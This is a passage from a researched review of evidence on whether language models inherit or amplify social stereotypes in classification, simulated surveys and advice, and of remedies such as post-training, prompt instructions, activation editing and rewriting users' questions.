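The chatbot's behavior is the same in every row. Training text is the most literal baseline, since the model learned from it. But companies seldom publish it, and it doesn't contain matched pairs of equally qualified candidates with salaries to compare. Population statistics are easy to find, but they usually lump together people in different jobs. Human advisers are the most useful baseline for someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot or a person. A simple model trained on the same records shows how much of the gap any statistical method would pick up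 from them.

Most audits of advice, including the one by Born and colleagues, have none of these baselines, so they can show that a gap exists but not that the models made an existing gap larger.

### A test on census, credit and court records

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues cite *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (Liu, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that models inherit and amplify bias. In that study, GPT-3.5 received rows from three tables of records and sorted the people in them into two classes, rather than giving advice.

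The Adult dataset comes from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict from facts such as age, occupation and marital status whether someone earned more than $50,000. The task for German Credit is to predict whether a bank customer is a good or bad risk, and for COMPAS, whether an offender will commit another crime within two years. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained two traditional classifiers on the same records: a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, and a small neural network.

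Among people who earned over $50,000, GPT-3.5 correctly identified 84.0% of the men and only 35.7% of the women, a gap of 48.3 percentage points. The small neural network's gap was 12.3 points. Among offenders who did not commit another crime, GPT-3.5 correctly classified 89.3% of those who were not Black and 56.0% of those who were, a gap of about 33 points, compared with about 20 for both traditional classifiers. The exception was German Credit, where GPT-3.5 treated men and women nearly the same because it called about 98% of the customers good risks, but its accuracy was close to chance.

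The published accuracy and error rates imply that about 30% of the men and 13% of the women in the census data earned over $50,000, a gap of 17 points. GPT-3.5 classified 46% of the men and 6.5% of the women as earning that much, a gap of 40 points. In COMPAS, the real difference between Black and other offenders was about 12 points. It grew to 27 points in the random forest's predictions and 42 in GPT-3.5's.

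The simple classifier also enlarged the COMPAS gap, though less than GPT-3.5 did. A classifier gives each person the more probable label. If 60% of a group stay out of trouble and the classifier has no other information about them, it predicts that all of them will.

Liu and colleagues then put 50 solved examples in each prompt, which reduced the census gap from 48.3 to 27.1 points. When they reversed the answers in the examples, labeling high earners as low earners and vice versa, the gap shrank to 3.7 points in women's favor. Accuracy fell from 90% to 68% for women and from 78% to 61% for men. The researchers regard this as further evidence that the bias lies in the model and not just in the records. The evidence is weak, because reversed examples also interfere with what the model has learned about education and working hours, and a model that answered at random would have no gap either.

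The better evidence for inheritance is that GPT-3.5 had the gap before it was given any examples, so the gap must have come from its earlier training. Deleting the sex column cut the gap to 27.3 points. Some of the rest may come from columns that reveal sex indirectly, such as one that can contain "husband" or "wife".

After fine-tuning on the full set of records, GPT-3.5's gap on the census data was about 7 points, smaller than the neural network's. The paper therefore supports the claim that models "inherit" stereotypes, but it supports the claim that they "amplify" them only for an untuned GPT-3.5 on two of the three datasets, compared with real rates or simple classifiers. It tested one model, now more than three years old, with one prompt per dataset.

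### The slope across 41 occupations

One way to measure exaggeration is to plot a model's figures against the real ones. If women hold 20%, 50% and 80% of the jobs in three occupations, a model that copies reality produces the same shares, and a line through the points has a slope of 1. If the model produces 10%, 50% and 90%, the slope is 1.33, and the model exaggerates the imbalance in the first and third occupations. If it produces 11%, 41% and 71%, the slope is still 1, but the model understates women's share of every occupation by 9 percentage points.

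van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, used a version of this measure on more than 1.5 million fictional workers. They had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium invent profiles for 41 American occupations and compared the results with government statistics. The table gives the results for the four models together. A slope above 1 means exaggeration, and the shift is the difference from reality in an occupation where the group's share is typical.

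| Group | Slope | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Asian workers | 3.10 | +3.4 |
| White workers | 2.13 | −32.1 |
| Hispanic workers | 1.43 | +9.4 |
| Women | 1.17 | −6.1 |
| Black workers | 0.11 | −10.8 |

The slope for Black workers is misleading without the shift. A slope below 1 normally means that a model makes occupations less segregated than they are, but here Black workers almost disappeared from most occupations and remained mainly in a few stereotyped ones, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's profiles. A loss of about 10 points also matters far more for a group with a small share of most occupations than for a majority.

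The large negative shift for white workers comes partly from how workers were labeled. In the government figures, a Hispanic worker also has a race and can count as white, but the models gave fewer than 1% of their workers more than one label. The shift for women is unreliable because it is negative for the four models together, but three of the four have positive shifts of 7 to 11 points when analyzed separately.

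The models seem to have exaggerated gender imbalances partly by repeatedly choosing the most likely option. In the typical occupation, every worker that DeepSeek or Mistral invented had the same gender. If 60% of the people in a job are women and a model always picks the likelier gender, all the workers it invents will be women, even if it learned the 60% figure perfectly.

That can't be the whole explanation, because in 27 of 164 combinations of occupation and model, the model's majority gender was the opposite of the real one. Of these reversals, 20 favored women. In the US, 23% of chefs are women, but all four models made most of their chefs women. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in reality. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that developers went too far in trying to make models more inclusive, though they did not test this.

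### How much of an opinion a group explains

Another measure considers how closely people's answers follow their group. The share of variance explained, written $\eta^2$, is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups} + \text{variance within groups}}$$

It is 0 if the groups have the same average answer, and 1 if everyone in a group answers alike and the groups differ.

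*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gave four models the demographic details of real survey respondents and asked them to answer as each person would. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, compared with 60% to 69% among the simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for real people and up to 67% for a model.

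These are the most striking cases, but the median excess across the American questions was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. Part of that may come from the small simulated samples. Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from the full survey but simulated only about 100 people per question. With seven political groups and 100 people, chance alone would explain about 6% of the variance. That is too little to matter when comparing 10% with 60%, but it is as large as many of the typical differences.

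A high $\eta^2$ can also arise in two ways: the group averages can be far apart, or the members of each group can be very alike. Suppose liberals average 3 on some scale and conservatives 4, the two groups are the same size, and the standard deviation within each is 1.5. Politics then explains 10% of the variance. If a model keeps both averages right but reduces the standard deviation within each group to 0.37, politics explains 65%.

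Some of this uniformity comes from the task itself. The model is given only a few demographic facts about the respondent, so if it always gives its best guess, those facts determine almost everything it writes. A lookup table that returned the most common answer for each kind of person would be uniform in the same way. Chen and colleagues built such a table from separate survey data, and it predicted 58.9% of individual answers to the American questions correctly, matching the best language model. On questions about values in 63 countries, the table got 38.8% right and the models between 17.0% and 27.7%.

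The models also exaggerated the differences between groups, making the gaps between the most and least supportive groups two to four times as large as in reality. When Chen and colleagues used the models to find the group that felt most strongly about an issue, the result was wrong at least half the time. A company that planned its advertising this way would often target the wrong people.

### The ratio of two gaps

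*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the amplification ratio. Seven models answered 55 World Values Survey questions on behalf of each of 1,000 survey respondents. The models received either a short profile listing facts such as age, education and occupation, or a simulated conversation in which the same person asked for career or investment advice. The ratio is the distance between groups in a model's answers divided by the distance between the same groups in the real survey.

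| Model | Ratio with a profile | Ratio with a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.40 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Five of the seven models exaggerated group differences when given a profile, though Llama 3.1 70B did so by only 3%. Two did so when given a conversation. Zhong and colleagues propose that a bare list of demographic facts evokes a group stereotype, while a conversation contains details about the individual that compete with it. Different instructions could also explain some of the change. A model given a profile had to tailor its answer to the user's situation, while a model given a conversation was asked by the user to "assume you are me".

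Whether GPT-5.1 appears to exaggerate the differences between groups depends on the measure. When it was given a profile, its ratio was slightly below 1, so it did not enlarge them. But the spread of its answers within each group was only 55% of the human spread. On these figures, a trait that explained 10% of the variation among real people would explain about a quarter of the variation in GPT-5.1's answers.

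The models in these experiments were imitating or inventing people, which is a different task from advising them. A chatbot that imitates a 60-year-old woman should predict what she would say, while one that advises her should help her get what she wants. An exaggerated idea of what women want could affect the advice if the chatbot has to guess her goals, but it should matter less if she states them. An amplification ratio from a survey simulation therefore can't substitute for the ratio that an audit of advice lacks.

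### How a small difference can become a stereotype

*Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) offers one explanation for exaggeration, based on an economic theory of human stereotypes. The theory starts from a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people judge a trait typical of a group if it is much more common there than elsewhere, even if few members of the group have it. For example, many Americans think of Florida's residents as elderly. Only about 17% are over 65, but Florida differs most from the rest of the country in that age bracket.

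In the theory, such traits come to mind first and so get too much weight. Let $p_t$ be the true share of a group with trait $t$, and $q_t$ the share in a comparison group. The ratio $p_t/q_t$ is called the likelihood ratio. In one version of the model, the believed share is

$$\hat{p}_t = \frac{p_t\,(p_t/q_t)^{\theta}}{\sum_s p_s\,(p_s/q_s)^{\theta}}$$

The exponent $\theta$ sets how strongly beliefs are distorted, and the denominator sums over all possible traits so that the believed shares add up to 1. If $\theta$ is 0, beliefs are accurate.

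Suppose 20% of women and 10% of men want part-time work, and $\theta$ is 1. For women, the weight on wanting part-time work is 0.20 × (0.20 / 0.10) = 0.40, and the weight on not wanting it is 0.80 × (0.80 / 0.90) = 0.71. The believed share is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.71), or 36%. For men, the weights are 0.10 × (0.10 / 0.20) = 0.05 and 0.90 × (0.90 / 0.80) = 1.01, and the believed share is about 5%. The believed gap between women and men is therefore 31 percentage points, compared with a true gap of 10.

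The belief also depends on the comparison group. If 40% of some third group want part-time work, someone who compares women with that group will put the women's share at about 9%, even though the women's actual share hasn't changed.

Bordalo and colleagues call the true difference behind such a belief its "kernel of truth". They tested the theory on Americans' beliefs about the views of Democrats and Republicans, and found that people exaggerated real differences, especially on issues where the likelihood ratios were more extreme. The pattern is less clear for other groups. Many studies they cite found beliefs about race and gender to be roughly accurate, and a few found that people underestimate real differences.

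### Whether models work this way

Nobody has shown that language models weight traits by their likelihood ratios. The most direct attempt is *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, where each party stood on ten questions from a long-running American election survey, such as whether the government or private insurers should pay for health care. They then compared the models' answers with those of each party's supporters.

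They measured exaggeration with a number $\gamma$:

$$\text{predicted Republican average} = R + \gamma\,(R - D)$$

Here $R$ and $D$ are the true averages for Republicans and Democrats. If these are 4.5 and 3.5 on a seven-point scale, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 gives a prediction of 5.0. Human predictors had an average $\gamma$ of 0.44. The models' averages ranged from 0.59 to 1.66, so every model exaggerated more than people did on average, although results varied widely between questions. On a separate questionnaire about moral values, five models exaggerated the differences and Llama 3 8B understated them.

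Comparing the models with human predictors is fairer than comparing them with the parties' supporters. The question was where the *party* stands, and a party's platform can be more extreme than the views of its average voter, so a model that knew the platforms well would seem to exaggerate next to those voters.

Jeoung and colleagues also calculated an index meant to measure how strongly the likelihood ratios had influenced each prediction. The average was positive for all six models' predictions about Democrats but for only four models' predictions about Republicans. Even a positive index is weak evidence that the ratios caused the exaggeration, because on any one question it is positive whenever the model exaggerates in the direction the ratios predict, whatever the reason. A better test would check whether a model exaggerates more on questions with more extreme likelihood ratios, as Bordalo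 and colleagues did with people.

Another possible explanation is that models favor the most probable answer. For example, setting a model's temperature to one half squares the probability of each possible next word and then rescales the results. In the part-time example, this turns 20% into 6% and 10% into 1%. Such a model would underestimate both how many women and how many men want part-time work, whereas under the likelihood-ratio theory it would overestimate how many women do. The near-disappearance of Black workers in the occupation study fits a preference for the most probable answer fairly well, but the surplus of female chefs fits neither explanation.

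*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) describes a case that is harder for any theory of amplification to explain. The researchers showed people abstract art and inkblots and asked what came to mind. Other participants predicted what members of a group, such as Republicans or Democrats, would see. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B, did both tasks. The researchers then had a language model guess which group each set of words belonged to. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

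| Answers being sorted | Republican or Democrat | Woman or man |
|---|---|---|
| People's own associations | 49.3% | 53.8% |
| People's predictions about the groups | 65.0% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o mini answering as a group member | 50.5% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o mini's predictions about the groups | 90.4% | 84.9% |

Republicans and Democrats saw much the same things in the pictures. People expected moderate differences between the parties, but GPT-4o mini predicted differences so distinct that it could sort its own predictions by party with about 90% accuracy. It may have recognized its own stereotypes, but Llama also sorted the predictions by party with 83.8% accuracy.

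Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination" because the predicted differences matched no real ones. If two groups are identical, every likelihood ratio is 1 and the formula leaves beliefs unchanged, whatever the value of $\theta$. The models may have learned the differences elsewhere, such as from how people write about Republicans and Democrats in general. They would then still have inherited the differences, but from the training text rather than from any real difference in how the groups see inkblots. Further training on the participants' real answers did not remove the problem.

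### A pay gap smaller than the national one

Some evidence seems to point the other way. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) had seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, act as hiring managers. They gave the models 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns and asked separately how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire the person and how much to pay.

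The models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and generally rated women as better qualified. But most of them offered women less money. The largest gap was in Mistral's offers for consulting jobs, where women were offered 89 cents for every dollar offered to men. Averaged over all industries, the gap was under 3 cents. Gerszberg and colleagues point out that American women who work full time earn 84 cents for every dollar men earn, so even the largest gap was smaller than the national one.

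That comparison makes the models look fairer than they are. The national figure covers women and men in different occupations, with different hours and experience, while the models were given identical résumés for the same job. Suppose an economy has two jobs, paying men $100,000 and $50,000, and women in each job earn 2% less than men. If 60% of men but only 40% of women have the better-paid job, men average $80,000 and women $68,600. Women then earn about 86 cents for every dollar men earn, although women in the same job as men earn 98 cents. A model that offered women 97 cents for every dollar it offered men with the same résumé would look far fairer than the economy, but it would have widened the gap within the same job from 2 cents to 3.

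The hiring study can't show whether the models amplified or reduced the pay gap, because it has no baseline for what real employers would offer equally qualified men and women. The 89-cent figure is also the lowest from many combinations of model, industry and prompt, so Mistral's usual gap is probably smaller.

The occupation study has a closer baseline because it compares men and women in the same job. In the government data, men earned a median of $7,592 more a year across the occupations with enough data. In the profiles the models invented, the median gap was zero for three of the four models and $750 for Gemini. Gender thus had little effect on pay in the same profiles that made nearly all housekeepers Hispanic women, so whether a model exaggerates social differences depends on which difference you measure. The baseline doesn't hold experience or hours equal, and the study measured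 the salaries models invented for workers, not the salaries they would advise women to ask for.

### When people follow a biased system

A model's bias can also grow, or spread, through the people who use it. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot studied this in several experiments with a total of 1,401 participants, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. In one experiment, participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall. Half of the groups were sadder and half happier, but people answered "sad" about 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these answers labeled the groups "sad" about 65% of the time.

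This is amplification in the strict sense, because the baseline is the training data. People leaned 3 points towards "sad", and the network leaned 15. When new participants worked with the network, their own judgments gradually leaned further towards "sad". Seeing other people's answers had a weaker effect. In another experiment, participants looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. The pictures mostly showed white men, and afterwards participants were more likely to pick a white man when asked who was probably a financial manager.

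Hiring decisions can follow a system's recommendations even more closely. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington reported an experiment in 2025 in which 528 people acted as recruiters for 16 occupations. Without AI recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favored one race, participants did too, in up to about 90% of cases when the bias was severe. The participants were not professional recruiters. The researchers also created the recommendations with a known bias, so the experiment measures how people respond to bias, not how biased real systems are.

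In this experiment, one person followed the recommendation and another got or lost the job. Someone who asks for advice about her own pay may be more skeptical, because she knows her situation better than the chatbot does and a mistake will cost her money. But she sees only her own advice, while a recruiter can see that the recommended candidates are all white. The recruiting results could therefore overstate or understate what happens when people get advice for themselves.

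There is very little evidence on that question. The audits of pay, money and medical answers measured what models recommend, not what users did afterwards.

The effect of biased advice also depends on what people would have done without it, so even reliable figures on how often they comply would not be enough. Suppose women would normally ask for $4,000 less than equally qualified men, and a chatbot recommends that they ask for $2,400 less than those men. If everyone settles halfway between their own figure and the chatbot's, the gap in requests falls to $3,200, so the biased advice makes the outcome more equal. If women would have asked for only $1,000 less, the same advice increases the gap to $1,700. To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers could ask job seekers what they plan to request, randomly vary whether they get a chatbot's advice, and then record what they request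 and what employers offer.

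## What reduces the gaps

A developer can try to narrow a gap without knowing whether the model inherited or amplified it. Remedies include changing the training, adding instructions to the prompt, and altering the network's internal activity or the user's question. Researchers usually count a remedy as successful if it makes answers to different groups more alike, but this does not guarantee better advice for the group that was worse off.

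### What training did to name bias in ChatGPT

Eloundou and colleagues tested for name bias using real requests. They sorted 1.1 million opening messages that ChatGPT subscribers had sent up to January 2024 into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. OpenAI's models then answered the messages again as if the users had different first names. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the answers, which limited how many private chats people had to read.

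GPT-4o scored answers from the smaller GPT-4o mini on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity. The scores did not differ significantly by gender or race. But these scores come from a random sample of English chats, and averaging them can hide a gap in one kind of advice. Suppose 1 chat in 200 is about salary, and answers to women in those chats score one point lower out of 10. The overall averages would differ by only 0.005 points. A grader scoring accuracy and clarity might also give the same score to answers recommending $98,000 and $100,000.

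The researchers measured harmful stereotypes separately, by showing GPT-4o two answers to the same message. One message asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the woman gets teaching projects and the man gets engineering projects, the pair fits a stereotype. That can also happen by chance, so they subtracted the pairs that went the other way:

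$$H = F - R$$

Here $F$ is the share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype, and $R$ is the share that would fit one if the two answers changed places. If the model picks each meaning of "ECE" half the time regardless of the name, $F$ and $R$ are both 25% and $H$ is zero.

When the prompt revealed which answer had gone to which group, GPT-4o, the grader, called nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after the researchers swapped the groups. They solved this by hiding which group had received each answer and having GPT-4o work out which answer would stereotypically go to which group.

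$H$ for gender was below 0.1% on random chats in every model. It was higher for open-ended tasks and highest when users asked for a story. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% on stories, while the others stayed below 1% on every task.

To check GPT-4o's grading, the researchers had people rate 50 pairs of answers for gender stereotypes, and ran similar checks for race. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the average human rating for gender. For comparisons with white users, the correlation was 0.75 for Asian users, 0.67 for Black users and only 0.34 for Hispanic users, so the low rates of racial stereotyping are less certain. Ratings by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a rival company's model, matched human ratings about as well on gender (0.85), which makes it less likely that GPT-4o's ratings were biased in favour of OpenAI's models.

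The evidence about training comes from four models tested before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards a model for preferred answers. On 19 tasks, including career and medical advice, their rates of harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times lower afterward.

In one example, users named Melissa and Anthony asked GPT-4o mini "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, the model gave Melissa an answer about a ratio of adults to infants and Anthony one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The final version gave both the result of dividing 44 by 4, which is 11. The stereotype disappeared because both answers became correct, so training that makes answers more accurate may reduce some bias without targeting it. This would help less with salary advice, where there is no single correct figure.

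Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that other changes made after the earlier training stage may have contributed. More broadly, *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) states that researchers know little about how development choices affect fairness once people use a model. It recommends that developers study this themselves, or at least release enough information for outsiders to do so.

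### What developers publish now

OpenAI has turned the study into a routine test. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the models in July, describes over 600 short conversations in which the user gives a name, such as Ashley or Brian, and then makes a request, such as "Write a fairytale". OpenAI again uses GPT-4o to check for harmful differences between the answers to women's and men's names.

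OpenAI chose requests on which GPT-4o mini had shown a lot of bias, and describes them as about ten times harder than normal traffic. It therefore divides the result by ten and reports that as its estimate of bias in ordinary use.

Dividing by ten is reasonable only if the model under test shows about ten times as much bias on the difficult requests as on ordinary ones. That may have been true of GPT-4o mini but not of GPT-5.6. The selection could also make newer models look less biased than they are, because they may have weaknesses that GPT-4o mini didn't have, which the 600 conversations would miss.

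The score's main limitation is that it measures stereotyping rather than the quality of advice. A model could write equally adventurous fairy tales for Ashley and Brian and still tell Ashley to ask for a lower salary than Brian. The test also compares only male and female names, so it doesn't measure differences by race, age, dialect or education.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has no main section on bias, though the GPT-5.6 card had one. OpenAI may still run the test internally. The newer card reports scores for health answers, but an average score doesn't show whether some groups get worse answers.

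Anthropic's 2025 system cards for its Claude 4 models reported results on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people in short stories. In one story, an Asian man is caught with heroin and a Black man is there as a drug counselor, and the question is who uses drugs. BBQ tests third-person fairness, which is whether a model stereotypes people it reads about, but not whether the model would give those two men equally good advice.

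### Telling a model to ignore identity

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt, since it needs no retraining. In an early test at Anthropic, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had Claude 2.0 make yes-or-no decisions about people in 70 situations, such as whether to approve a loan (*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*). Without special instructions, the model tended to favor women. Eloundou and colleagues put women's advantage in the odds of a "yes" at roughly 34%, which would raise a 50% chance to about 57%. Adding instructions, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal, greatly reduced the differences between groups.

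Later work found that such instructions can fail under realistic conditions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks had models screen job applicants. Anti-bias prompts worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The differences favored Black applicants over white applicants and women over men.

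Both studies concern decisions about other people. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar instruction on answers to users. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 20B four sets of questions from users who stated one of 18 identities, such as "high school", "Muslim", "unemployed" or "senior citizen".

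They measured how much each model's score depended on the stated identity:

$$\text{PB} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i - \bar{s}|$$

Here $s_i$ is the score when the user states identity $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the average over all $n$ identities, and PB stands for "personalization bias". If a model gets 78%, 80% and 82% of questions right for three identities, PB is (2 + 0 + 2) / 3, or about 1.3 points. PB doesn't show which group did worse, and chance alone will usually make it greater than zero.

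Telling the models not to use the user's identity made the bias worse in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. It helped most with gpt-oss on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, where PB fell from 4.48 points to 0.61. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, the instruction raised PB by an average of 32%. Developers therefore need to test such an instruction on the particular model and type of question. These instructions can also stop a model from recognizing real differences between groups, as Wang and colleagues found in their study of difference awareness.

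Eloundou and colleagues supplied users' names to GPT-4o mini through either ChatGPT's memory feature or its "custom instructions", a profile that users can write. The custom instructions came with a message telling the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests and that it should mention the profile only when a request was directly related. Across the 66 tasks, harmful stereotypes were about twice as common with the memory feature as with custom instructions. The message may have reduced the stereotypes, but the two features could differ in other ways too.

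### Editing the network's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model's internal activity instead of its instructions. As a network processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers. By comparing these lists for applicants of different groups, researchers can find a direction along which the numbers vary with race or gender. They can then set every applicant to the same neutral position along that direction. In a simplified form,

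$$h' = h + (m - h \cdot v)\,v$$

where $h$ is the original list, $v$ is the direction (scaled to length 1), $h \cdot v$ is the applicant's position along it, and $m$ is the neutral position. If the position is 3 for one applicant and −1 for another, and $m$ is 1, both end up at 1. Everything in the list that is unrelated to $v$ stays the same.

This usually reduced the differences in interview rates to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%, while largely preserving the models' other abilities. Adding details about the employer weakened it less because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

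The method needs access to the network's internal activity, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it. It may also suit hiring better than advice, because an employer seldom has a good reason to consider an applicant's sex, while medical advice may depend on whether a user with abdominal pain could be pregnant. Nobody has shown that the edit would remove a stereotyped salary figure while still letting the model use a person's sex where it is relevant.

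### Removing identity from the question

A developer can instead remove the user's identity before the model answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues developed such a method after a test on Llama 3.3. They trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the model's internal activity. The classifier's accuracy stayed between 86% and 87% whichever identity the user stated, while the accuracy of the model's answers varied by up to 3.8 points. This suggests that the model has much the same factual knowledge for every user but doesn't always use it, so removing the identity from the question might be enough.

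Their method has three stages:

1. **Find the identity and judge its relevance.** A program searches the question for stated identities. A language model then considers, for each one, whether removing it would change the information needed to answer.
2. **Rewrite and answer.** A model deletes the irrelevant identities or replaces them with a neutral word such as "individual". The chatbot answers the rewritten question.
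3. **Adjust the style, if wanted.** The model can rewrite the answer to suit the user, for example in simpler language, without changing its content. A further check compares the two versions, and the user gets the neutral one if their meanings differ.

For example, a user writes that they are a high school student and asks about the sign of the covenant for Jewish males. The method deletes "high school student" but keeps "Jewish males", because the question makes no sense without it.

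The table shows the personalization bias in points, averaged over the three models, with only the first two stages in use.

| Questions | No remedy | Instruction to ignore identity | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 1.79 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| StrongReject (harmful requests) | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

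Zhang, Chen and colleagues report an average reduction of 77%. The average is about 69% if each of the 12 combinations of model and question set counts equally. The reported figure is higher because the method worked especially well on the very large gap in gpt-oss. A large reduction is to be expected either way, because once the method has deleted "I am a senior citizen" and "I am a teenager", the model receives nearly the same question from both users.

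The method did not make the answers worse. Llama got 80.5% of the TruthfulQA questions right with the method and 80.3% when users had stated no identity. The differences on the other three sets were just as small.

Rewriting also worked on three phrases from real chats. Adding "I was born in 1985" to the TruthfulQA questions changed Llama's accuracy by about 2 points, and rewriting reduced the change to 0.08. The plain instruction did slightly better there, at 0.05, but didn't help when the user wrote "I am interning at a company".

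The third stage addresses the loss of personalization. The researchers had Llama adapt its answers to high school students and people with PhDs. Telling it to match its style to the user produced a clear difference in reading level, but also increased the bias on two of the three question sets. Having Llama write a neutral answer first and then adapt it kept the bias low. A user with less education could therefore get simpler wording without the loss of accuracy seen with Claude 3 Opus.

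### What the rewriting can remove

People checked 500 rewritten TruthfulQA questions and agreed with 98.8% of the rewrites. In one error, the method wrongly removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. In another, it wrongly kept "full-time worker" in a question about whether Americans work longer hours than they used to.

Advice is a harder test than TruthfulQA, where a stated identity seldom affects the right answer. For the girl with a history of anorexia in Kempermann and colleagues' study, removing "17-year-old" could make the answer more dangerous. OpenAI trains its models to treat young users differently, and reports that GPT-6 Astra applies stricter limits on topics such as eating disorders when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. Deleting users' ages from their questions would remove one of the signals that trigger those limits.

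The relevance check could also reintroduce a stereotype. If a woman asks what salary to request, the checking model may classify her gender as relevant, perhaps because it has learned to associate women with lower pay. It would then leave "woman" in the question, and the chatbot could still recommend a lower figure. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested factual questions and harmful requests, so their results don't show how often this would happen with salary questions.

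The method deals only with identities that users state outright. It doesn't change dialect or writing style, and it could easily miss a first name. Rewriting every message in standard English might remove some of these cues, but could also change the user's meaning. The full process takes up to five model calls per question instead of one, which makes answers slower and more expensive.

### Models that pass the test but keep the association

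A model can learn to avoid offensive statements about a group without losing the associations behind them. Hofmann and colleagues found this with dialect. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues found it with names and group labels. They tested eight models trained to avoid bias, using 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

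One of their tests adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words with groups. A model has no comparable reaction time, so the researchers had it assign words to two names or groups. A model scores as biased if it repeatedly makes pairings such as "science" with Ben and "poetry" with Julia. A second test described two people and had the model decide which should do what. The models' answers showed widespread stereotypes on these tests, even though their answers to direct questions looked largely unbiased.

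*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after alignment, the training that makes a model helpful and harmless. Alignment reduced open bias but increased bias on word-association tests. When "black" could refer to a color or a race, the aligned models represented race less strongly in their early layers. The paper suggests that training against racism doesn't take effect when a model doesn't represent a prompt as being about race. Strengthening the representation of race in the early layers reduced the bias.

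That seems to contradict Karvonen and Marks, who reduced bias by removing information about race. Both findings may be right, because they involve different problems. In a hiring prompt, race can influence a decision that should ignore it, so removing it helps. In a word-association test, the model has to assign the words to the two groups anyway, and recognizing that the subject is race may make it avoid the stereotype. The finding about "black" and "white" may also be partly about colors. People often associate darkness with danger in contexts unrelated to race, and a model that reads "black" as a color could repeat those associations.

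There is also evidence that such associations don't always affect what a model does. Morehouse, Pan and colleagues, in *Bias Transmission in Large Language Models* (2024), found that GPT-4 associated occupations with genders but that this had little effect on tasks such as evaluating cover letters. Eloundou and colleagues report that Morehouse's team also had GPT-4 write cover letters for different users and found no significant difference in quality. However, GPT-4 also graded the letters, so it could have missed its own faults.

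Tests that force a choice between two people can make a small preference look large. If a model associates Ben with science slightly more than it does Julia, it may pick him every time. In a real chat, Julia would ask only about herself, and the model could recommend science to her too. Bai, Wang and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that training leaves associations in place, but weaker evidence of how much worse Julia's advice would be.

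### Supplying facts in place of guesses

If a model uses identity to guess missing facts, supplying those facts should narrow the gap. Suppose a model assumes that a man has 10 years of experience and a woman applying for the same job has 8, and it adds $1,500 to the recommended salary for each year. It will recommend $3,000 more for the man. If both users say they have 9 years, that difference disappears.

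But giving the model facts about the user removes only the part of the gap that came from guessing those facts. If the model also subtracts $1,000 whenever the user has a woman's name, that part of the gap will remain however long her résumé is. Foltyn and Olsson's audit of investment advice is consistent with this, but the effect of district in Mahajan's Indian data is too hard to separate from the effect of age to count as evidence.

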